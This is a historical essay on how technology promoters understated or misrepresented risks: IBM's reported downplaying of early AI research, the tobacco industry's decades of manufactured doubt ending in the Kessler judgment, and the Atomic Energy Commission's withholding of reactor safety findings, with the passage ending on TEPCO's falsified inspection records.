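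Lovelace's remark was true of IBM's programs but misleading. Samuel had told his program how to play checkers and how to learn from its games, and by 1964 it consistently beat him. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in Fortune, reports that Samuel thought the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and that no machine would do anything until people had shown it how to proceed. But he also expected that within about twenty years businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees, and that programs would modify their own rules and design more powerful machines. A customer who had heard only that the computer was a quick moron would not have expected any of this.

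The campaign is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. McCarthy supports part of the story. He remembered "actual hostility" to artificial intelligence at IBM, connected it partly with sales, and said the company discontinued the work in 1959. But he was a consultant rather than a manager, speaking almost fifty years later, and he said only that IBM had "somehow" decided AI was a bad idea.

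The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* describes a more ordinary loss of interest. IBM supported early AI research and welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories after the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. Work on checkers and chess continued, but an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. The passage does not mention frightened customers. However, the history relies largely on published accounts and interviews and uses few company records, so it cannot rule out a sales motive. IBM may have dropped the research both because it looked unpromising and because the sales department disliked it.

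Forty years after her first book, McCorduck wrote in *This Could Be Important* (2019) that she first heard "the usual story" from Samuel. In this version, the worried executive is Thomas Watson Sr., who died in June 1956, about three years before McCarthy's date for the end of the research. She also remembered full-page IBM advertisements from around 1981, which reassured the public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. Those advertisements are better evidence than the anecdote because readers can check them in old newspapers, but they appeared two decades later.

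Even if McCorduck's first account is entirely accurate, it doesn't establish strategic understatement. The sales executives feared their customers' reaction, but nothing shows that they thought the programs would harm anybody. They may have believed that a computer was a quick moron, which was a fair description in 1959 of a machine that did payroll. They were playing down what computers could do, and the backlash they feared was lost sales, the weakest kind. The account comes close to strategic understatement only because a manager who asked whether a computer could think may have wanted to know whether it would take his job.

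### How the IBM story grew

Later writers have made the episode more dramatic. In *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, a column for IBM users, Rozek (2014) claims that news from the Dartmouth workshop frightened customers so badly that orders for the 701 "dried up", and that the financial damage led IBM to suspend AI research. Rozek gives no source, and the dates make the claim very unlikely. IBM shipped only 19 of these machines and introduced a successor, the 704, in 1954, so few orders can have remained by the time of the workshop in the summer of 1956.

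Rozek also says the workshop announced that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a forecast that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1965. NCCU says Samuel went to Europe to join IBM's competitors after IBM suspended its AI projects, but Burck found him in 1964 working as a consultant to IBM's director of research.

The surviving evidence consists of a story that Samuel told McCorduck, some support from McCarthy, and an internal report whose reasons remain unclear. It makes a sales motive plausible, but it is much weaker than the evidence against Ethyl, where the companies' own doctors recorded what they knew in 1924.

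### Researchers who promised too much

While IBM's sales staff were reportedly playing the computer down, some academic researchers were doing the opposite. In 1957 Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion.
- A computer would discover an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music of aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

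With three years left, Simon told Fortune he stood by all of this. In 1997, forty years after the forecast, an IBM computer became the first to beat the reigning world chess champion in a match. Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted in the same Fortune article that computers would in many ways be smarter than people within thirty years. He thought a machine capable of reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, and that "if we loaf, we may never have it".

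Simon probably believed his forecast and was wrong, although it looks like hype and researchers who depended on grants had a reason to sound ambitious. He named specific achievements and a deadline, and he repeated the forecast when the deadline was close enough to embarrass him. Someone who only wanted attention would have gone quiet by then. Journalists made things worse. According to National Academies Press, the researchers' bold visions grew into "excessive claims" as news of the work reached the public.

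McCarthy admitted to the same optimism. He had expected a group of clever people to make substantial progress on AI in a single summer at Dartmouth, which he later called "very much over optimistic". He also described making the opposite error at MIT, where he chaired a study that recommended timesharing, a system that lets many people use one computer at once. He gave a cautious estimate of the cost, which turned out too high. The figure "scared them into stalling", and in 2007 he said his mistake was not underestimating the cost.

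The story is about money, not harm, but few promoters have explained so plainly why candour can look like a bad tactic. McCarthy was also impatient with people who asked whether users would like the system. When MIT asked for a market study, he thought that was like asking ditch diggers whether steam shovels were a good idea.

Salesmen had reason to make the computer sound stupid to customers who might worry that it would replace them, while researchers had reason to make it sound brilliant to funders who wanted to pay for something important. Someone who relied on either group's public statements to judge the technology in 1960 would have learned more about the group's audience than about the computer.

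### What happened to jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 62 million employed Americans in 1955 and about 73 million in 1966. Job growth was uneven, and unemployment came close to 7% in both 1958 and 1961, which revived the fear of automation. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that computers would cause more unemployment than a free-enterprise economy could handle. Burck dismissed its members as "offbeat" and predicted that the computer would be remembered for sustaining America's economic growth.

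Congress wanted a more careful answer, and in August 1964 it created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. The central finding of its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, was that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Output per hour in the private economy had been rising by about 3.2% a year since 1947, faster than the roughly 2% of the preceding decades, but not dramatically so. The commission blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years mainly on economic growth too slow to employ everybody, which it thought the government could correct through taxes and spending.

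Its members still expected some displaced workers to need help, and they recommended public jobs for people whom no private employer would hire, a minimum income for poor families, and a better system for matching workers with vacancies. Even writers who believed that machines brought long-run benefits had already acknowledged the harm to individual workers. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Automation Progress vs Problem*, from 1963, called technological unemployment "an unmistakable reality" for the individuals concerned, whatever happened to total employment.

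The promoters were therefore right about the number of jobs but far too reassuring about who would bear the losses. A man of fifty who had spent his life repairing steam locomotives in Altoona gained little from an opening for a television repairman in another state. Compton and the 1955 subcommittee had both acknowledged this, but Fairless had not when he attacked the "propaganda". Employment forecasts, including those AI executives now make, can be right about the total number of jobs and still mislead the people most at risk.

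### Who lost credibility

There is little sign that manufacturers suffered for their optimism. Employment had grown, unemployment was below 4% in 1966, and the forecasts that looked worst were those of mass joblessness. The president had also put the head of IBM on the national commission, which he is unlikely to have done if the public had distrusted the company on the subject.

AI researchers did not suffer quickly for their forecasts either. Large-scale government money arrived in 1962, five years after Simon's forecasts, and National Academies Press describes what followed as a "golden age". For the first ten to fifteen years, researchers could work almost without regard to immediate applications. NCCU attributes nearly a decade of stagnation after the late 1960s to fear of AI and disappointment over what computers could do. McCarthy thought the field kept repeating a cycle in which somebody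 announces that the old methods have failed and a new idea will succeed, the idea attracts propaganda and money, and after a while it disappoints too.

IBM had spent years telling the public that computers could never think, and this led at least one informed listener, McCorduck, to doubt its head of research when he told her the truth. In 1983 she and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum published a book that criticised IBM for its aversion to AI. Soon afterwards Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice president for science and research, told her at a party that the company had no such bias, although until a few years earlier it had not seen much potential in programs that reason with symbols. McCorduck was unconvinced because she had seen the advertisements about dumb machines, and a legislative assistant had told her weeks before that IBM would back government spending on a new generation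 of computers only if nobody called them AI machines. At the same party someone else told her that Gomory had given a talk about ten years earlier describing AI as the wave of the future, and she eventually decided that he had been right about the company.

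## Cigarettes, from the 1953 Plaza Hotel meeting to court-ordered corrections

Lawsuits eventually made public millions of pages from American cigarette companies, whereas few papers survive to show what IBM's sales executives feared. The cigarette companies' papers show that their scientists came to accept that smoking caused grave harm, while the companies told the public for more than forty years that nobody had proved it.

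### The evidence by 1953

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, according to the review *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Much stronger evidence came in 1950 from Britain, where Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had asked hospital patients how much they smoked. Only two of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other diseases. Doll and Hill called this a "real association". But patients may misremember their habits, and some other factor might lead people both to smoke and to get cancer. So in 1951 Doll and Hill began following British doctors to see which of them fell ill.

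In 1953 the American researcher Ernst Wynder and his colleagues painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and 44% of the mice developed cancers. Mouse skin is very different from a smoker's lungs, but the experiment added laboratory evidence to the statistical evidence linking smoking to cancer.

In 1953 it was still possible to doubt honestly that smoking was linked to lung cancer. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the federal judge, Kessler (2006), dated the scientific consensus to the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But at least one person inside the companies had already reviewed the literature carefully. Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm the link between lung cancer and heavy, prolonged smoking. He thought the animal tests were inconclusive but indicated "the probable presence of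 carcinogenic agents".

### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

In mid-December 1953 Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, gathered the heads of the biggest cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where they met Hill & Knowlton, the country's most influential public relations firm. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to 14 December and PBS's *A Council of War* to the 15th. According to PBS, the executives thought the new studies linking smoking to cancer might threaten the industry's existence. In a memo on 24 December, Hill & Knowlton called the cancer link "a serious problem of public relations" and lamented that nobody could "stop people from being interested in their health".

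The companies agreed not to compete on safety. *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the appeal of Kessler's judgment, quotes a planning memo that ruled out any claim that a filter or anything else made one brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". The agreement suited the group because advertising one cigarette as safer would have implied that the others were dangerous. But the companies soon broke it, and filters and "low tar" brands became a very profitable way to reassure worried customers.

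John Hill, who ran the public relations firm, had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s. Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* describes the options Hill and his staff considered. They rejected advertising as the main tool because everybody knows advertisers are self-interested. They also thought it short-sighted to attack researchers personally or simply announce that cigarettes were safe. Science had a reputation for being impartial, so they decided the industry needed its own scientists.

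The first product of this plan was, all the same, an advertisement. "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" appeared on 4 January 1954 in 448 newspapers in 258 cities, with an estimated 43 million readers. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text and its sponsors, who included tobacco growers and warehouse owners as well as manufacturers. It cited "distinguished authorities" for four points:

- Research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer.
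- The authorities did not agree on the cause.
- There was no proof that smoking was one of the causes.
- The statistics could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life.

The sponsors then added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

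Much of this was defensible in January 1954, although some of the authorities the industry cited had said the cancer theory might have merit and needed more research. It is also unclear how many of the sponsors disbelieved what they signed. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, said that many officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false, and the companies argued at trial fifty years later that their pledges had been sincere. Teague's survey establishes what one chemist thought, but not whether the president of Reynolds agreed.

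The case that the industry was strategically understating harm becomes much stronger within a few years. In 1956 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, reported that the smoke of Camel cigarettes contained several compounds of a type that can cause cancer, and wrote that the company needed a way to remove them. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist met leading researchers inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, and all but one believed that smoking causes lung cancer. By 1962 Rodgman was calling the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". The next year, Reynolds wrote to a schoolteacher that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease.

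### How the companies manufactured doubt

Hill & Knowlton ran the research committee from the floor below its offices in the Empire State Building. The companies chose the scientific advisory board, and none of its original members was known to favour the theory that smoking causes cancer. The scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist. His deputy, Robert Hockett, came from a foundation that the sugar industry had set up in 1943 to fund research supporting its position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

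Respectable researchers disagreed in 1953 about whether smoking caused cancer, so the strategy did not depend on bribing scientists. Hill's staff looked for researchers who distrusted statistics or had another theory of cancer, and the companies could then give them money and publicity. The public heard a good deal from these sceptics but could not easily tell how few they were or who had sought them out.

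The committee spent its money mostly on possible causes of disease other than smoking. In 1959 Little listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. These were sensible topics, and some of the work was probably good. But each additional possible cause also made it easier to say that cancer was a complicated disease and that critics were unfairly singling out cigarettes.

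Little said in a court case in 1960 that the committee hadn't studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that it caused cancer. He said the committee hadn't done animal experiments either, because he thought they were relevant only to animals, and that it didn't sponsor studies of disease in human populations. Yet in 1957 he had written that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" settled the matter. Without animals, the only direct experiment would be to make people smoke for decades and see whether they died, which no ethical scientist would do. The industry could therefore keep calling for more research indefinitely, whatever other scientists found.

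The industry advertised its research spending, which came to more than $300 million over about forty years. A reader could easily take this as evidence that scientists had searched hard and found nothing. In a 1989 survey of researchers funded by the committee's successor, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Most of those surveyed believed that smoking caused serious disease. Their opinions did the companies little damage because press releases mentioned the grants but not the recipients' views.

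People in the industry described the arrangement openly to each other. In 1970 the director of research at Philip Morris wrote, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation". Two years later Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, summarised nearly twenty years of strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought the strategy had worked in the courts and in politics but was failing with the public, who needed "ready made credible alternatives" to believe in. One alternative he proposed was that smokers differ from other people in ways that make them ill, an objection that had been fair in 1950.

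The industry sometimes cast doubt on research by making false claims. In 1981 an independent study found a correlation between secondhand smoke and lung cancer, and the Tobacco Institute announced in advertisements and press releases that the study contained a statistical error. According to the D.C. Circuit, industry consultants had told the Institute and two companies that the study was correct and that the Institute knew there was no such error.

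Other industries had begun similar campaigns before the tobacco industry did. The lead industry was paying for Kehoe's laboratory long before the Plaza meeting, and the sugar foundation was a decade older than the tobacco committee. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* cites the view of Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive, that the tobacco industry created the model for such campaigns, but this overstates its role. The cigarette companies ran their campaign on a larger scale and for longer, and they left better records.

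### What became of the promises

In 2002 Cummings, Morley and Hyland compared the Frank Statement with the companies' later conduct, using public statements made since 1954, internal papers and opinion polls. Many of the papers came from a set of 116 documents that lawyers for the state of Connecticut had compiled to show that the companies had misled people, so the sample leans towards damaging evidence. The researchers concluded that the companies had kept none of their three main promises.

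| Promise in 1954 | What followed |
|---|---|
| The products are not injurious to health | Companies maintained through 1999 that nobody had proved harm |
| Aid for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" | Large grants, mostly for work remote from smoking |
| Close cooperation with public health authorities | Companies left findings on carcinogens unpublished and fought regulation |

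The researchers also searched a government database of more than 63,000 publications on smoking and health for papers by 29 senior executives and scientists connected with the industry. They found fewer than 100, and few concerned smokers' health. Junior staff may have published more, but this is a very small output for companies that had promised their research would provide answers.

Polls give mixed evidence about how well the campaign worked. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In September 1999, 92% did. So the campaign didn't stop most people from learning this, though it may have delayed them. Smokers were less clear about their own risk. In a 1970 study that Reynolds sponsored, 68% of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or didn't know. In 1995, between 30% and 40% of smokers did not acknowledge that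 they had a higher risk of heart disease and cancer than other people.

Cummings and his colleagues partly blame the companies for these mistakes. That is plausible, but their data cannot show how much the companies contributed, because there was no comparable public that had never seen the industry's publicity. Smokers also have their own reasons to be optimistic, and many expect to quit before they fall ill. The polls are stronger evidence about the companies, which commissioned some of them and so knew that their customers were misinformed.

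### Leaks, testimony and the 1998 settlement

The strategy helped the companies for about four decades. Until the 1990s they passed as legitimate participants in public debate, according to *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens*, and the National Cancer Institute invited them to help plan a less hazardous cigarette. Manufactured doubt doesn't fully explain their survival, since nicotine is addictive and many people who believed the warnings kept smoking.

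On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. Each said he believed nicotine was not addictive. A statement about one's own belief is very hard to prove false, and prosecutors never charged any of them with perjury. The next month someone anonymously mailed about 4,000 pages of internal papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies, to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco.

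The first research based on industry papers was published in 1995, and that summer Waxman entered company research reports into the Congressional Record in *Tobacco and America's Youth* (1995). The industry papers showed that fear of regulation had also been a motive. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 plan, written for a major British-based company, which shows that the industry knew voluntary marketing codes were ineffective but promoted them to head off compulsory rules and gain credibility with governments.

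Meanwhile, states were suing to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Minnesota's case produced a public depository of company documents. In November 1998 the major companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement also closed the research committee (by then called the Council for Tobacco Research), the Tobacco Institute and an organization that had worked on secondhand smoke.

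Even then, the companies admitted as little as they could. In October 1999 Philip Morris said on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases. Many readers took this as a confession. A few months later, a letter to the financial regulator on the company's behalf said that the website was not a public admission that cigarettes cause illness. The announcement was a palter, because Philip Morris had truthfully reported the consensus and let people assume that it agreed.

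### The Kessler judgment

The federal government filed its own suit in September 1999 under a racketeering law, accusing the companies of a long conspiracy to defraud smokers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million before the trial because eleven senior executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents. The trial lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported.

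She found that they had falsely denied:

- that smoking causes disease
- that nicotine is addictive
- that they controlled nicotine levels to sustain addiction
- that "light" cigarettes are no safer
- that they marketed to young people
- that secondhand smoke is harmful

She also found that they had suppressed research and documents. The government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately held back less hazardous designs.

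R.J. Reynolds (2010) raised the best objection when it asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. It complained that the courts had not found that any individual said something he believed to be false. A spokesman might have been sincere if he never heard what the company's chemists knew.

The D.C. Circuit had already considered this argument in 2009. Like the companies, it was suspicious of "collective intent", the idea that a court can find that a company lied by combining what different employees knew. But it held that Kessler had enough evidence about particular people. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research had told him otherwise. William Kloepfer, who ran public relations for the Tobacco Institute, warned its president that a court might find they were "making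 false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never met a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. The executives he spoke to discussed how to respond to the evidence and didn't dispute it. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2010.

The standard for fraud is slightly lower than the standard for strategic understatement, because reckless disregard for whether a statement is true can be enough for fraud, while strategic understatement requires a private belief that the harm is worse than stated. The evidence about Kloepfer and the executives whom Farone knew largely establishes that they held such a belief. For some other executives, the court inferred knowledge from their rank and from how widely their colleagues accepted the facts.

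Addiction is a more complicated example, because the meaning of the word had changed. The companies told the D.C. Circuit that they had only kept to an older, narrower definition. The court rejected this because Kessler had found a concerted effort to misrepresent how hard it is to quit. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1997 the head of Philip Morris testified that if cigarettes were addictive, they were much more like Gummi Bears. Farone testified that executives, scientists and marketing staff at Philip Morris widely accepted that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking.

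### An awkward example of a new technology

The cigarette case is the best documented in this history, but in some ways it is a poor guide to the others. By 1953 cigarettes were an established product with millions of dependent customers, whereas Ethyl in the 1920s had been asking a nervous public to accept something unfamiliar.

Their motives were different as well. Hill & Knowlton did worry about public fear, and in a 1953 paper it asked how to free smokers from the "guilty fear" they would feel whenever they lit up. But the danger was that smokers would quit or sue. Nobody expected a panic in which people might hurt themselves or smash machinery. Kessler found that the companies had acted for financial gain and had hidden research partly to limit their liability. Those motives are closer to ordinary fraud than to fear of a public backlash.

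"Light" cigarettes fit the subject better because they were a new design that the companies promoted as a technical improvement. Tiny air holes in the filters produced low tar readings on a testing machine. But smokers used to a certain dose of nicotine puff harder, inhale more deeply or cover the holes with their fingers, so they take in more tar than the machine does. A British American Tobacco memo described this in 1978. For some time the companies understood it better than regulators did, and they kept selling these brands to smokers worried about their health.

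### The corrections

Kessler ordered less than the government wanted. An appeals court had already ruled that the racketeering law did not allow her to take the companies' past profits, and she refused to make them fund a national programme to help people quit. The *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia banned false statements about cigarettes and words such as "light" and "mild" in their marketing. It also required the companies to keep their internal documents online. Philip Morris and Reynolds later agreed to pay $6.25 million towards public access to such documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds Settle with Justice Department*.

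Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers, largely escaped these orders. It had admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and had helped the authorities against the others. Kessler concluded that it had left the conspiracy and was unlikely to offend again.

The remaining manufacturers had to publish corrective statements about the effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, the control of nicotine, and secondhand smoke. Television advertisements were due to begin by February 2007. The companies appealed repeatedly, often over the wording, and Kessler eventually called their delays "a waste of precious time, energy, and money for all concerned", quoted in Public Citizen's *Read a federal judge's opinion in the government's RICO litigation*. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that the statements first appeared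 on prime-time television and in major newspapers in November 2017.

An earlier version of the statements, which Public Citizen published, said that the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public". That was the most important sentence, but the appeals court held that corrective statements could not refer to past misconduct. The final introduction said only that a federal court had ordered the companies to make the statement. The broadcasts told viewers that smoking causes lung cancer, which more than nine in ten Americans had already known in 1999, but did not mention that the companies had spent forty years denying it.

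## Nuclear power, from the Atomic Energy Commission to Fukushima

The cigarette companies had to pay for their own scientists and publicists, while American nuclear companies had the support of a government agency. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted reactors and decided whether they were safe enough to build.

In 1954, Congress gave the AEC the duties of promoting and regulating nuclear power, in addition to its main work of making nuclear weapons. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) lists some of the resulting roles, including subsidiser, publicist, inspector and enforcer. A warning from the inspectors could damage the publicists' work, and both groups answered to the same five commissioners. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, mostly wanted more reactors too.

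Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety duties in 1975, and he had complete access to the files. His position might have made him too kind to the AEC, but the NRC also had a reason to look better than its predecessor, and he is often sharply critical of the AEC.

### The Fermi reactor, 1956

In January 1956 a group of companies centered on the utility Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, to be named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs by turning the common form of uranium into plutonium. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

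Nobody in the United States had run a breeder close to this size. The AEC's experimental breeder in Idaho produced 1.7 megawatts of electricity, and the Detroit group planned one that would produce 100. In November 1955, part of the Idaho reactor's core had melted during a deliberately risky test, after the operator misunderstood an order and used a slow shutdown method. The reactor was also dangerous because, under some conditions, its chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter.

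The AEC consulted its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. On 6 June 1956 the panel replied that it knew of nothing to show that the Fermi reactor was unsafe, but that it had "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It wanted a much larger research programme and could not say whether the results would arrive in time. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor on the panel, told AEC staff that he was about 95% confident that research would settle the matter, but that some colleagues were only 50% confident. He also warned that new technologies always produce surprises, often from "matters of apparently trivial detail".

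*Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and Walker, describes how the advice reached Congress. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony in August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the panel's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee while arguing for a bigger research budget. Murray also told Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of the Joint Committee, about the conclusions. Anderson later recalled that Murray thought the AEC was going to ignore the warning.

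Anderson demanded the panel's letter. At a meeting on 11 July, the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, argued that handing it over would make it harder for the agency to regulate. Harold Price, who ran licensing, feared that people would misread the letter without knowing the discussions around it. These were respectable reasons, since advisers may be less frank if they expect outsiders to read their advice. But the AEC's minutes also record the fear that releasing the letter might lead to "public pressures against construction" and endanger the development of nuclear power. *Recap of Meeting No. 1214*, by the agency's secretary (McCool, 1956), records another decision from that day, to prepare a letter asking the House committee to delete part of Murray's testimony from its transcript.

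The AEC sent Anderson the panel's letter with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and his committee sent it straight back. Anderson then told the governor of Michigan what the panel had concluded. The governor asked the AEC for a copy of the letter, and the AEC refused.

On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one to let construction begin, on condition that the company solve the safety problems before running the reactor. Murray, who voted against, asked the others to mention in the press release that the vote was not unanimous, but they refused.

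The commissioners' case for confidentiality became untenable in the autumn, when three trade unions demanded a hearing and accused the AEC of suppressing the panel's letter. Price had also given the company a copy in June, so the AEC had withheld from the governor a safety warning that the reactor's builders had possessed for months. In October the AEC released the letter and told the Joint Committee that asking for confidentiality had been "a mistake". The next year Congress made the AEC adopt more open licensing procedures.

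Mazuzan reports no sign that Strauss and the two commissioners who voted with him privately thought the reactor would be dangerous. Harold Vance, one of the three, said the chances of solving the problems were very good and insisted that the announcement call the permit "conditional". They tried to hide their advisers' doubts, which were greater than their own. The record therefore shows that they feared a public reaction, but what they said was close to what they believed. The reactor eventually ran. In October 1966 a loose metal plate, the kind of trivial detail Brooks had warned about, blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, without a dangerous release of radiation.

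### The accident study that the AEC didn't finish

The AEC was also candid at times. In 1957 it published an estimate of how many people its technology might kill, which very few promoters of any technology have done. WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of the worst accident a large reactor might have, estimated that such an accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

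The AEC had a practical reason for doing so. Private insurers would cover a nuclear plant up to only $60 million, and utilities would not build without more. Congress wanted an estimate of the risk before it passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover. The Act was due to expire in 1967. In 1964 Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee casually asked whether the AEC would update the study before it sought an extension, and a commissioner said yes.

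Some officials hoped for better news because engineers had learned a lot about reactor safety since 1957. But reactors had also become larger, so they contained more radioactive material. Kenneth Downes, who ran the study at Brookhaven, assumed that the core melted, every safety system failed and something tore a large hole in the containment building. Under these assumptions, radioactivity might spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

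| | 1957 study | 1964–65 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of the reactor | 100–200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Deaths in the worst case | 3,400 | 45,000 in one early estimate |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe, per reactor | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion (an educated guess) | At most 1 in 500 from operating records; perhaps 1 in a billion in experts' judgment |

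These numbers were uncertain. At one point the Brookhaven scientists expected the consequences to be 40 to 100 times worse than estimated in 1957, but their damage estimate was about two and a half times the old one. They soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries, because the figures were doubtful and sure to cause an emotional reaction.

The 1-in-500 figure was an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). A consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation, calculated it from records of about 1,500 reactor-years of operation. If the chance were 1 in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (499/500)^1500, or about 5%. A clean record of that length is therefore good evidence that the chance is no higher than 1 in 500, but it is too short to show whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or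 1 in a billion. The firm's experts thought the real figure was much lower than their limit, though they had no data to prove it.

The AEC needed Congress to believe that an accident could be bad enough to require government insurance, but it also needed people who lived near proposed reactors not to dwell on that accident. Stanley Szawlewicz, of the AEC's reactor development division, warned that opponents of nuclear power, including the coal lobby, would quote the worst case and ignore any statement about how unlikely it was. William Cottrell, a safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, feared that the study would be "quite detrimental" to the use of nuclear science.

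The AEC showed drafts of the study to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body. The chairman, Harold Vann, suggested sending Congress only a brief statement. Many delegates at an American Nuclear Society meeting in February 1965 wanted the AEC to abandon the study. They complained that people usually quoted the 1957 version out of context.

Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge, first proposed a short summary without numbers, followed months later by a detailed technical report. Commissioner John Palfrey made the clearest argument for publishing. The AEC was considering reactors in cities while asking for the insurance law to continue. Palfrey told his colleagues that this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too big for the manufacturers and utilities to bear. He said "we will look still worse" if the AEC also held back the Brookhaven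 work.

Palfrey lost the argument and then went along with the decision. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. He wrote that a major accident was even less likely than before, but that the consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* to print nothing about the revision. That spring the AEC had reached an informal truce with the coal lobby, in which the AEC's people would stop attacking coal over air pollution and the lobby's people would stop attacking nuclear power over safety.

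In August David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a proposed reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for the new study. Palfrey eventually answered that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". This was technically true but misleading, because the AEC had stopped work before finishing a final version but had long drafts. Pesonen didn't believe him, and in The Nation in October 1965 he accused the AEC of suppressing the study. The AEC repeated Palfrey's answer. The working papers later became public, and by June 1980 the journalist Grossman (1980) could request a page of them from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by document number.

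This is a stronger case of strategic understatement than the Fermi letter, though only on one point. AEC officials believed a catastrophe was extremely unlikely and told the public so, but they were less honest about how bad it could be. The phrase "substantially more" was true, but no reader would have guessed from it that one estimate of the deaths had risen from 3,400 to 45,000. The officials chose the vague wording on purpose, and their fear of critics is well documented. In their defence, the estimate described an accident in which everything failed at once, and several of them thought it too unrealistic to be useful.

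Walker considers the fear understandable and the decision "inept as well as ill-advised". Too many people knew about the study for the AEC to keep it quiet, so opponents could accuse the agency of secrecy as well as cite a frightening number. Anderson and Holifield had both called in 1956 for Congress to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. Congress did so when it abolished the AEC, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975.

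### TEPCO's inspection records

In August 2002, before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator announced that the country's largest electricity company, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had falsified inspection records at its three nuclear plants in the 1980s and 1990s. There were 29 suspected cases, some involving cracks in the steel shroud around a reactor's core. Kei Sugaoka, a former General Electric inspector, had tipped off the government two years earlier. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

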